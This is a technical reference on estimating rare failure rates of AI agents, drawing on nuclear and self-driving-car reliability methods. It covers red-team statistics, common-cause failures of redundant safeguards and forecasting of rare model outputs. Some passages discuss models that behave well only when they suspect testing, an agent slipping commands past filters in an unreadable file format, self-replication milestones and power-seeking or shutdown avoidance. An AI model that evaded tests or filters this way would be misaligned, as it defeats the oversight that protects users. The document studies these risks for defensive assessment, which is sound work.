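In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 14 years to drive that far.

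Zhao and colleagues, who revisit the RAND study, reported in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A large commercial fleet can cover 300 million real miles, but it does this by carrying the public, so much of the evidence arrives after the decision to deploy. Proving that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver would take 30 billion miles without a fatal accident, which remains out of reach.

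### Red-team suites

AI developers often test a model with a red-team suite, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure limit to these suites. If a model produces no harmful output on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite in the comparison, the bound is 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench.

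Kaur also asks how much a clean run should change the mind of someone who is undecided between two harm rates, p and half of p. A clean run is likelier at the lower rate, so it shifts the odds that way. With n prompts, the odds on the higher rate shrink by a factor of about

exp(−np/2)

Halving those odds takes about 1.4/p prompts with no failures, which is 138 prompts if p is 1 in 100 and about 14,000 if p is 1 in 10,000. A laboratory that can run at most 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even if it sees no failures. Certifying a lower failure rate requires other evidence, such as extrapolation from milder or more common behaviour.

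The exact threshold depends on how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then require the odds that the model is unsafe to fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 92,000 prompts when p is 1 in 10,000. Comparing p with zero instead of p/2 halves the number of prompts needed.

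Small test suites work well for common harms. A model with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Even a run with exactly one harmful output is about 7 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

Better attacks can provide more evidence about a model's safety than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts who adapt as they go can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If they fail to break a model, the odds that it is safe increase by a factor of 9. Getting the same increase from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team can break 85% of safe models as well as 90% of unsafe ones, its failure to break a model increases the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

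The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends, because each prompt builds on the last. To weigh the result, a laboratory needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

### Starting from a prior

The careless and careful laboratories got the same confidence limit because the calculation left out everything known before the test. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge through a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, does give a probability that the rate is below some limit.

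The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests with no failures, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost identical to the rule of three's bound of 3/n. Reading 95% confidence as 95% probability therefore amounts to assuming a uniform prior.

A posterior also allows the analyst to average the lifetime risk over all the possible rates, instead of calculating it at the upper limit. In the example, five million tasks behind two safeguards carry as much risk as 500 tasks with no safeguards, because only 1 dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini's formula then gives the chance of at least one failure as

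500 ÷ (30,000 + 500) = 1.6%

The same test record therefore supports a lifetime bound of 4.9% at 95% confidence and, under a uniform prior, a plain probability of 1.6%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that later calculations should use the average rate because the upper limit can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that limit gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The average rate under the paper's prior is 1 in 14,000, which gives 5.3%. Using the upper limit seemed cautious, but it understated the chance that Casey was ill.

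This problem doesn't arise in the example deployment, where a higher rate of dangerous actions always means a higher lifetime risk. A different problem might arise, because *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such upper limits compounds their pessimism. If the safeguards' 1% miss rates were also upper limits, the product of all three figures would be much more cautious than 95% confidence suggests.

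Standard priors also have a weakness, because they give different limits when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, concentrates probability near 0 and 1. It puts the agent's 95% limit at about 1 in 15,600 and the lifetime bound at about 3%. More extreme priors can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. Winkler and colleagues add that these priors put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events.

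Some researchers prefer a prior based on real knowledge. Suppose an old dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000, and doctors have given a new one to 167 patients without any reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new dye's risk. A prior whose mean is the old dye's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, gives a limit of 0.11%. That is 16 times lower, so most of the reassurance comes from the prior, and it is unfounded if the new dye is less like the old one than the doctors think.

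### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a complete probability distribution for a new system's failure rate, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of their beliefs. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor makes a single statement, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim the assessor wants to make.

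After a clean record, that worst prior has only two possible rates. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most L, and has prior confidence θ that it meets a stricter goal, g. The worst prior puts all of θ on g itself, because among the rates that meet the goal, g is the least likely to give a clean record. It puts the rest just above L, because among the rates that would make the claim false, that one is the most likely to give a clean record. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the claim are about

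θ/(1 − θ) × exp(n(L − g))

For 95% probability the odds must be 19 to 1. With 30,000 clean tasks and a goal of 1 in 100,000, the example becomes

| Prior confidence in the goal | 95% limit on dangerous actions | Lifetime bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 5,500 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 1 in 9,200 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1 in 29,000 | 1.7% |

An assessor with good grounds for confidence can therefore claim a much lower upper bound on the failure rate than the rule of three gives, while a doubtful assessor should claim a higher one.

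The developer's history is one possible justification for the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n attempts. Someone who began with no opinion of the method should give the next attempt a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 9/10 after eight successes. But showing that each of the eight earlier agents met a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks per agent without a failure. The ninth agent would also have to resemble the others in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

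The method also does not make extreme targets testable. An assessor who is 90% sure that an aircraft system fails at most once in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million hours without a failure to claim, with 95% probability, that it fails at most once in a billion hours. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the two-point prior is the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's stated beliefs, so using it does not require believing that every other failure rate is impossible. They also stress that the method is conservative about only one claim at a time. The most pessimistic prior for a limit on the failure rate is not the most pessimistic prior for the chance of surviving the next million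 tasks, so an analyst who cares about lifetime risk should ideally apply the method directly to the chance of survival.

A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a hazard. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even a deliberately conservative analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the log records the monitor's failures but not their type.

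### Tests that are not independent

To get 30,000 test tasks, testers are more likely to write 1,000 and produce 30 variants of each, by changing names, dates and wording, than to write every task separately. An agent that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too, so testers learn less from the other 29 than from the first.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, then n tests are worth about

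n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. The reason is simple when failures are rare. If the agent fails on one variant, it fails on each of the others with probability of about r, so each failure has on average (m − 1)r companions. For a given failure rate, failures that come in clumps are spread over fewer groups, and a clean record is more likely.

In the example, with groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 30,000 tasks give as much information as about 7,700 independent ones. The limit on dangerous actions rises to about 1 in 2,600, and the lifetime bound rises from 4.9% to about 18%.

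| Correlation within groups of 30 | Effective number of tests | Lifetime bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 4.9% |
| 0.01 | 23,300 | 6.2% |
| 0.1 | 7,700 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 54% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 78% |

Kaur cautions that using the effective number in the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb, and recommends the beta-binomial model, which draws each group's failure rate from a beta distribution. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, this model gives a lifetime bound of about 10%, compared with 18% from the zero-failure formula. That formula is close to the worst case for rare failures, so its bound is safer for a developer who knows the correlation but not the pattern behind it.

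Testers can't estimate the correlation from tests with no failures, because every result is the same. They would have to estimate it from a related behaviour that does vary, such as milder mistakes.

Published results often omit the information needed to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not include the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

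A more radical worry is that all the tests might be related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers assessors who want to show that a nuclear protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. If they allow a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated, their worst-case confidence in this claim rises as tests without a failure accumulate, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero.

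A long run of tests without failures can lower confidence in a system, because a sceptic may begin to suspect that the tests are dependent. If all the tests pass or fail together, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 99.9% chance of a clean record, whether there are ten tests or ten million. If the tests are independent, ten million clean results are very unlikely unless the system is extraordinarily reliable. The loss of confidence is a worst case, and an assessor who can rule out positive correlation between tests avoids it. For AI developers, that means varying the tasks and checking the marking program, since running more variants of the same task would not help.

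### Tests that do not resemble deployment

Even a large set of independent tests bounds the failure rate only for the kind of task it contains. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program's accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs to match the real population.

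The same weighting can greatly change the result in the example. Suppose again that the agent can do serious damage only in the one task in ten that changes live data, and that it passes all 30,000 tests. If 3,000 of the tests were of this kind, the limit over all tasks stays at 1 in 10,000. If only 300 were, perhaps because live data is awkward to set up in a test, the limit is 1 in 100 for live-data tasks and 1 in 1,000 averaged over all tasks, and the lifetime bound rises to 39%.

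Weighting works only for kinds of task that the tests include. If the tests omit a kind of task, passing all of them puts no limit on how often the agent fails at that kind. Kaur compared two red-team suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is expected because most users aren't attackers. The suites may well be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

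He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that differences between a simulator and the real world can lead testers to underestimate the risk. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The tests would then sample only its behaviour under observation, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the bound.

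## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A clean record on 30,000 tasks does little to distinguish an agent that attempts a dangerous action once in 100,000 tasks from one that does so once in a billion. But over five million tasks, the first would attempt about 50 dangerous actions and the second probably none. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people now use language models so heavily that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

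To tell the two agents apart, developers need evidence other than a count of failures. They can measure how close each test came to failure, examine the model's internal calculations, test the steps of a failure separately, or study near misses. Each method depends on an assumption that developers can't fully check with the data it produces.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A test usually records only whether the model's answer was bad. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of producing a bad answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

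Very small probabilities are measurable because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Multiplying these along one particular harmful answer gives the probability of that answer, even if the model never produces it. The method then has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
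3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three standard distributions, under fairly general conditions on how the draws are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest of their scores tends to follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight at high scores.

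Each tenfold increase in queries therefore divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same number. In the invented example below, the developers measure the first two rows and find that the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so they divide it by 1.5 again for each later row.

| Queries | Highest probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
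| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹ | 1 in 15 |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They put the queries to four versions of Anthropic's Claude and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of 250. The average error of the forecasts fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

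The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is the better bias, but a developer who relied on the method would still get false reassurance about one time in three.

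The forecasts were much closer, within a factor of 1.5 on average, in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of dangerous information. The researchers had to estimate each probability from 100 to 500 sampled answers, so they could only measure probabilities of roughly 1% or more. They also forecast how strongly a developer's standing instructions might push a model towards seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

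A lifetime bound requires the chance that at least one query gets a bad answer, which depends on all the queries and not only the worst. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast this chance for up to 500,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average. If the estimate of 0.05 expected failures in the example deployment were 20 times too low, the true number would be 1, and the lifetime risk would be 63% instead of 4.9%.

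The method mainly assumes that the line stays straight beyond the ten queries that determine it. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that triggers completely different behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, and the line would not reflect it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten values are sensitive to chance and that the test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. Their deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests, and the queries in both came from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it.

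*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same theory to 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from 30% of these 7,725 versions gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%. This is a much shorter extrapolation, from about 2,300 queries to 5,400, and an easier one if paraphrases of the same query appeared in both sets. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning the agent so that a forecast from a few tasks comes closer to its actual worst case. Developers would then have a better idea of how badly the agent could fail before releasing it, though it would not necessarily be safer.

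For the example deployment, going from 30,000 tests to five million tasks is about a 170-fold increase, within the range of ratios that Jones and colleagues tried. The first step is the difficult one, because a dangerous action may come after hundreds of smaller ones and take many forms, so the probability of any single answer doesn't measure its risk. The developers would have to run each task many times. Even 100 runs per task would come to three million runs, or three years of the agent's work, and on most tasks with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous action, those runs would not detect it.

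### Estimating small probabilities from inside the model

This kind of forecast would fail for an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because its test queries would all look safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that produces one. The estimate would come from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer.

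Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and that each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Random testing could not measure a probability this small, however many tests were run. But the estimate holds only if the 20 features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

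The proposal may be useful even with rough estimates, which might be enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model that tries to misbehave only outside tests should occasionally mistake a test for real use. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model's rate of catastrophic behaviour during tests, though tiny, would be far higher than that of a harmless model, which would almost never produce a complicated catastrophe by accident.

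The probability of a bad input is sometimes easy to estimate even when nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a number with 256 binary digits. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen number, but the hash scrambles inputs so thoroughly that every number is about equally likely, so the probability of getting the chosen one is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

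Wu and Hilton compared this approach with *importance sampling*, which does look for bad inputs. The tester deliberately makes them more common in the sample, then corrects for having done so. Suppose that one task in a million mentions an obsolete file format, and that an agent makes a dangerous mistake in half of those tasks. A tester who writes 1,000 tasks and mentions the format in half of them will see about 250 mistakes. Such tasks are 500,000 times as common in the sample as in reality, so each mistake counts as only 1/500,000 of one:

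250 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000005

or one in two million, which is correct. Ordinary testing would need about two million tasks to see a single mistake. The catch is that the tester has to know, or discover, what sets off the mistakes. If there is a second cause that the sample doesn't cover, the estimate will be too low.

The experiment used small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were short strings of random words or code, and the rare event was the model ranking one particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton chose events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the events to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

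Their best activation-based method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent. The table shows average squared errors converted into typical error factors, so 5 means an estimate about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
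|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every event | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each word adjusted separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole input adjusted together | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did better at every size. Giving the activation method many more examples improved it only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption limited it. The Alignment Research Center likewise reports that its approach has not yet beaten importance sampling.

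These error factors make all the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have the true probabilities, which are what the developer is trying to find. They also note that for the rarest events, importance sampling often finds no bad input and so estimates their probability as zero.

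One method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a collection of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target word, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of the nine rounds needed to reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion. The altered copies have to resemble activations that real inputs would produce, which the method measures using a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs.

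When overestimates and underestimates count equally, this method beats the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized heavily, recombining activations can do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who needs an upper bound may reasonably prefer that bias, although past overestimates don't guarantee that the next estimate will also be too high.

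This work is far from producing a usable failure rate for an AI agent. The models were tiny, and the rare event was the output of a single word fragment, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton point out that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

### Splitting a failure into milestones

Some failures take several steps. An agent setting itself up on a rented server, for example, might have to open an account, pay for it, copy its files and start the program. Testers can prepare the situation at the start of each step, or milestone, and check whether the agent completes that step. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini models. On one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone.

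Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what a record of failed attempts in testing implies about an agent that makes many attempts after release. Failure is the safe outcome here, because the agent is attempting something dangerous. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

Let the task have k milestones, let the agent pass each with probability p, and let it make B attempts, where one attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can begin at about B different points and has probability pᵏ at each, so the chance of completing the task is about

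Bpᵏ

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed (k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and the chance becomes about

(Bp)ᵏ/k!

These approximations hold when there are many attempts and p is small. Bpᵏ must also be small for the first, and Bp for the second. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

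The Gemini record provides a worked example. It contains 40 clean tests, ten at each milestone. If the agent passes every milestone with the same probability p, the reasoning behind the rule of three, at 97.5% confidence, gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

One milestone could be much easier than this, but only if others were harder, and the product of the four probabilities is greatest when they are equal. If failures send the agent back to the start, a run of four successes can begin at B − 3 points. The risk is therefore at most

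(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports only 10 attempts. The approximation is poor here because Bp is close to 1, so this limit comes from the exact chance of at least four successes, which is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. Many real tasks are probably somewhere between the two cases. An account the agent has opened will usually still be there after a later step fails, but a security system might lock the agent out and make it start over.

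Milestones can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a developer wants to show, at the same confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-step task in a million attempts. If every failure means starting over, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' method needs about 1,200 milestone tests without a success, while testing the whole task would take about 37 billion. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, even the milestone method needs 16 million tests.

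This saving comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps, which is valid only if success at one step doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed at the next than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden shared variable can break the bound. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent keeps its progress. In each run, there is a probability r that the agent has some advantage, such as a useful tool, that makes every attempt succeed. Otherwise every attempt fails.

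Tests that start afresh at either milestone will measure a success rate of r. The model predicts that the agent will complete both in two attempts with probability r², but the true probability is r. If r is 1%, the model predicts 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100. In the example with 40 clean tests, a shared variable of this kind could give the agent an 8.8% chance of completing all four milestones in its first four attempts, although the bound allows only a 1% chance over 169 attempts.

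The tests can't rule this out, because each begins from a prepared state and ends after one step. They also can't show whether the agent would reach similar states by itself, or whether it could skip a milestone by taking another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. A few complete runs would therefore be a useful check, though far too few to measure the risk directly.

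### Scoring near misses

Once a system is in service, its near misses also provide evidence. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the American programme for studying them to two recommendations. In 1978, the committee that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* urged the agency to use the study's methods to analyse precursors, events that could have led to an accident. After Three Mile Island, a special inquiry called for the agency to evaluate operating experience systematically across the industry.

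The programme gives each event one of two kinds of score. If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was out of order but nothing happened that could have started an accident, the score is how much the problem raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

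The pipe-break example from the start of this reference illustrates both. Suppose that the pipe really does break, but power and cooling work and nobody is harmed. Power had a 0.002 chance of failing and cooling a further 0.003, so the event scores about 0.005, or 1 in 200. Now suppose instead that no pipe breaks, but the plant discovers that its diesel generators have been broken for a year. Without them, the chance that power fails when the plant needs it rises from 0.002 to 0.021. Since the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the score is

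0.0001 × 0.019 = 0.0000019

or about 2 in a million. A full analysis would add the risk from every other initiating event.

| Score | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

The lowest threshold is sometimes higher for an event that could have started an accident, so that routine shutdowns don't count as precursors. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The event scored 6 in a million, but the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million, so the NRC did not classify it as a precursor.

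Most reported events are less serious than they first appear. Plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Initial screening removed 141, and analysts found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding with no event report. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1, with a score of 4 in a million.

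A count of precursors can be misleading because some carry much more risk than others. The NRC identified 74 between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried as much risk as 67 of the others, so a year with one serious precursor could be worse than a year with 20 minor ones.

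The scores depend on the risk model that produces them. If the model omits a way for the core to melt, an event that nearly melted the core that way might score close to zero. But the NRC also uses precursors to correct its models, for example by adding ways in which several components can fail together.

AI developers have disclosed incidents in which an agent did something dangerous without causing lasting harm. Analysts could use these incidents to fill gaps in a fault tree, because they can show that a type of failure is possible, which safeguards the agent got past and what stopped it. To estimate a failure rate, however, analysts would also need the number of tasks the agents performed and some idea of how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported. Disclosures could double in a year because agents became more dangerous, because people used them twice as much or because developers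 looked harder for incidents. Although reactor operators are legally required to report specified events, the NRC still found a precursor that had no event report.

To score an AI incident as the NRC does, an analyst would also need the probability that it could have ended in serious harm. The NRC calculates this with a risk model of each plant, but the analyst would usually have to build a model of the AI system first. The example deployment is simple enough to score. Any attempt at a dangerous action scores 1 in 10,000, which is its chance of getting past both safeguards. If the first safeguard misses the action and only the second stops it, the score is 1 in 100, or 100 times that of an ordinary attempt. The developers can expect about five such incidents over five years but only 0.05 failures, so they could learn a good deal from near misses long before the first failure. Both scores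 depend on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

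## How shared causes defeat redundant safeguards

In the example deployment, the agent attempts about 500 dangerous actions in five years. The lifetime risk is 4.9% if the two safeguards, which each miss 1% of those actions, fail independently. But if both safeguards are filters that scan for suspicious commands, and the agent puts a command in a file format that neither can read, the second filter adds no protection against that action.

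### Limits on a joint failure

The two miss rates don't determine how often both safeguards miss the same action. The full formula has a conditional probability in it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Independence means that the second factor is the ordinary 1%. It could be anything from 0, if the second safeguard catches everything that the first misses, to 100%, if it catches none of it. For any two miss rates a and b,

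max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because two safeguards can't both miss an action more often than either one does. The lower limit is above zero only for poor safeguards, whose miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one filter misses 70% of actions and another misses 60%, both must miss the same action at least 30% of the time.

| Chance that the second safeguard misses what the first missed | Both miss | Lifetime risk |
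|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 |
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 92% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 99.3% |

Every row is consistent with two safeguards that each miss 1%, so testing them separately can't show which row is correct.

The more safeguards a system has, the more the chance that they all fail depends on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1 in 10, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

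### The beta-factor model

Nuclear plants install standby pumps and diesel generators in twos and threes so that one can fail without causing an accident. In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail from one shared cause, such as a mechanic who fits the wrong seal to every pump. Analysts can't list all such causes in advance, so they estimate what share of a component's failures comes from causes that also disable its duplicates.

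The beta-factor model calls this share β. Let Q be the probability that one component fails when the plant needs it. For a pair, the calculation has three steps:

1. Split Q into a common-cause part, βQ, and an independent part, (1 − β)Q.
2. Multiply only the independent parts, which gives ((1 − β)Q)² for two separate failures.
3. Add βQ, the probability that the common cause disables both at once.

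P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose that in the example, 10% of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause. Then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

or about 1 in 925. With 500 dangerous actions, the expected number of failures rises from 0.05 to 0.54, and the lifetime bound rises from 4.9% to 42%. Each safeguard still misses only 1% of dangerous actions. The difference is that once the first has missed one, the second now has an 11% chance of missing it too.

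| Shared fraction of misses (β) | Both miss | Lifetime bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 9.4% |
| 2% | 1 in 3,400 | 14% |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 26% |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 42% |
| 15% | 1 in 640 | 54% |

The common-cause part is larger than the independent part once β exceeds roughly Q, which is 1% here. Shared causes therefore matter more for good safeguards than for bad ones. If the developers cut both miss rates to 0.1%, independent safeguards would let through a hundredth as many dangerous actions as before, but safeguards with β still at 10% would let through about a tenth as many.

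### Three or more components

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables the whole group. If the developers added a third safeguard with the same 10% share of common-cause failures, the chance that all three miss an action would be about 1 in 1,000, hardly better than the 1 in 925 with two. This estimate is too pessimistic if some causes affect only two of the three.

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes two successors that allow for such causes. The Multiple Greek Letter model keeps β as the probability that a failed component's cause also disables at least one other. It adds γ, the probability that a cause which disables two components disables a third. The chance that all three fail is then

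((1 − β)Q)³ + (3/2) × (1 − β)Q × β(1 − γ)Q + βγQ

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers a shared failure of two safeguards plus a separate failure of the third, and the last covers a single cause that disables all three. The factor of 3/2 arises because there are three possible pairs and each safeguard divides its two-way failures between two partners. With β at 10% and γ at 50%, the lifetime bound is 22%, and all three safeguards miss an action about once in 1,970 times, compared with once in a million if they failed independently.

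The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, starts from counts of events. For a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail:

αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Analysts can read these fractions directly from maintenance records, then convert them into β and γ if they prefer. In the NRC's version, α₂ equals β for a pair.

### Estimates from plant records

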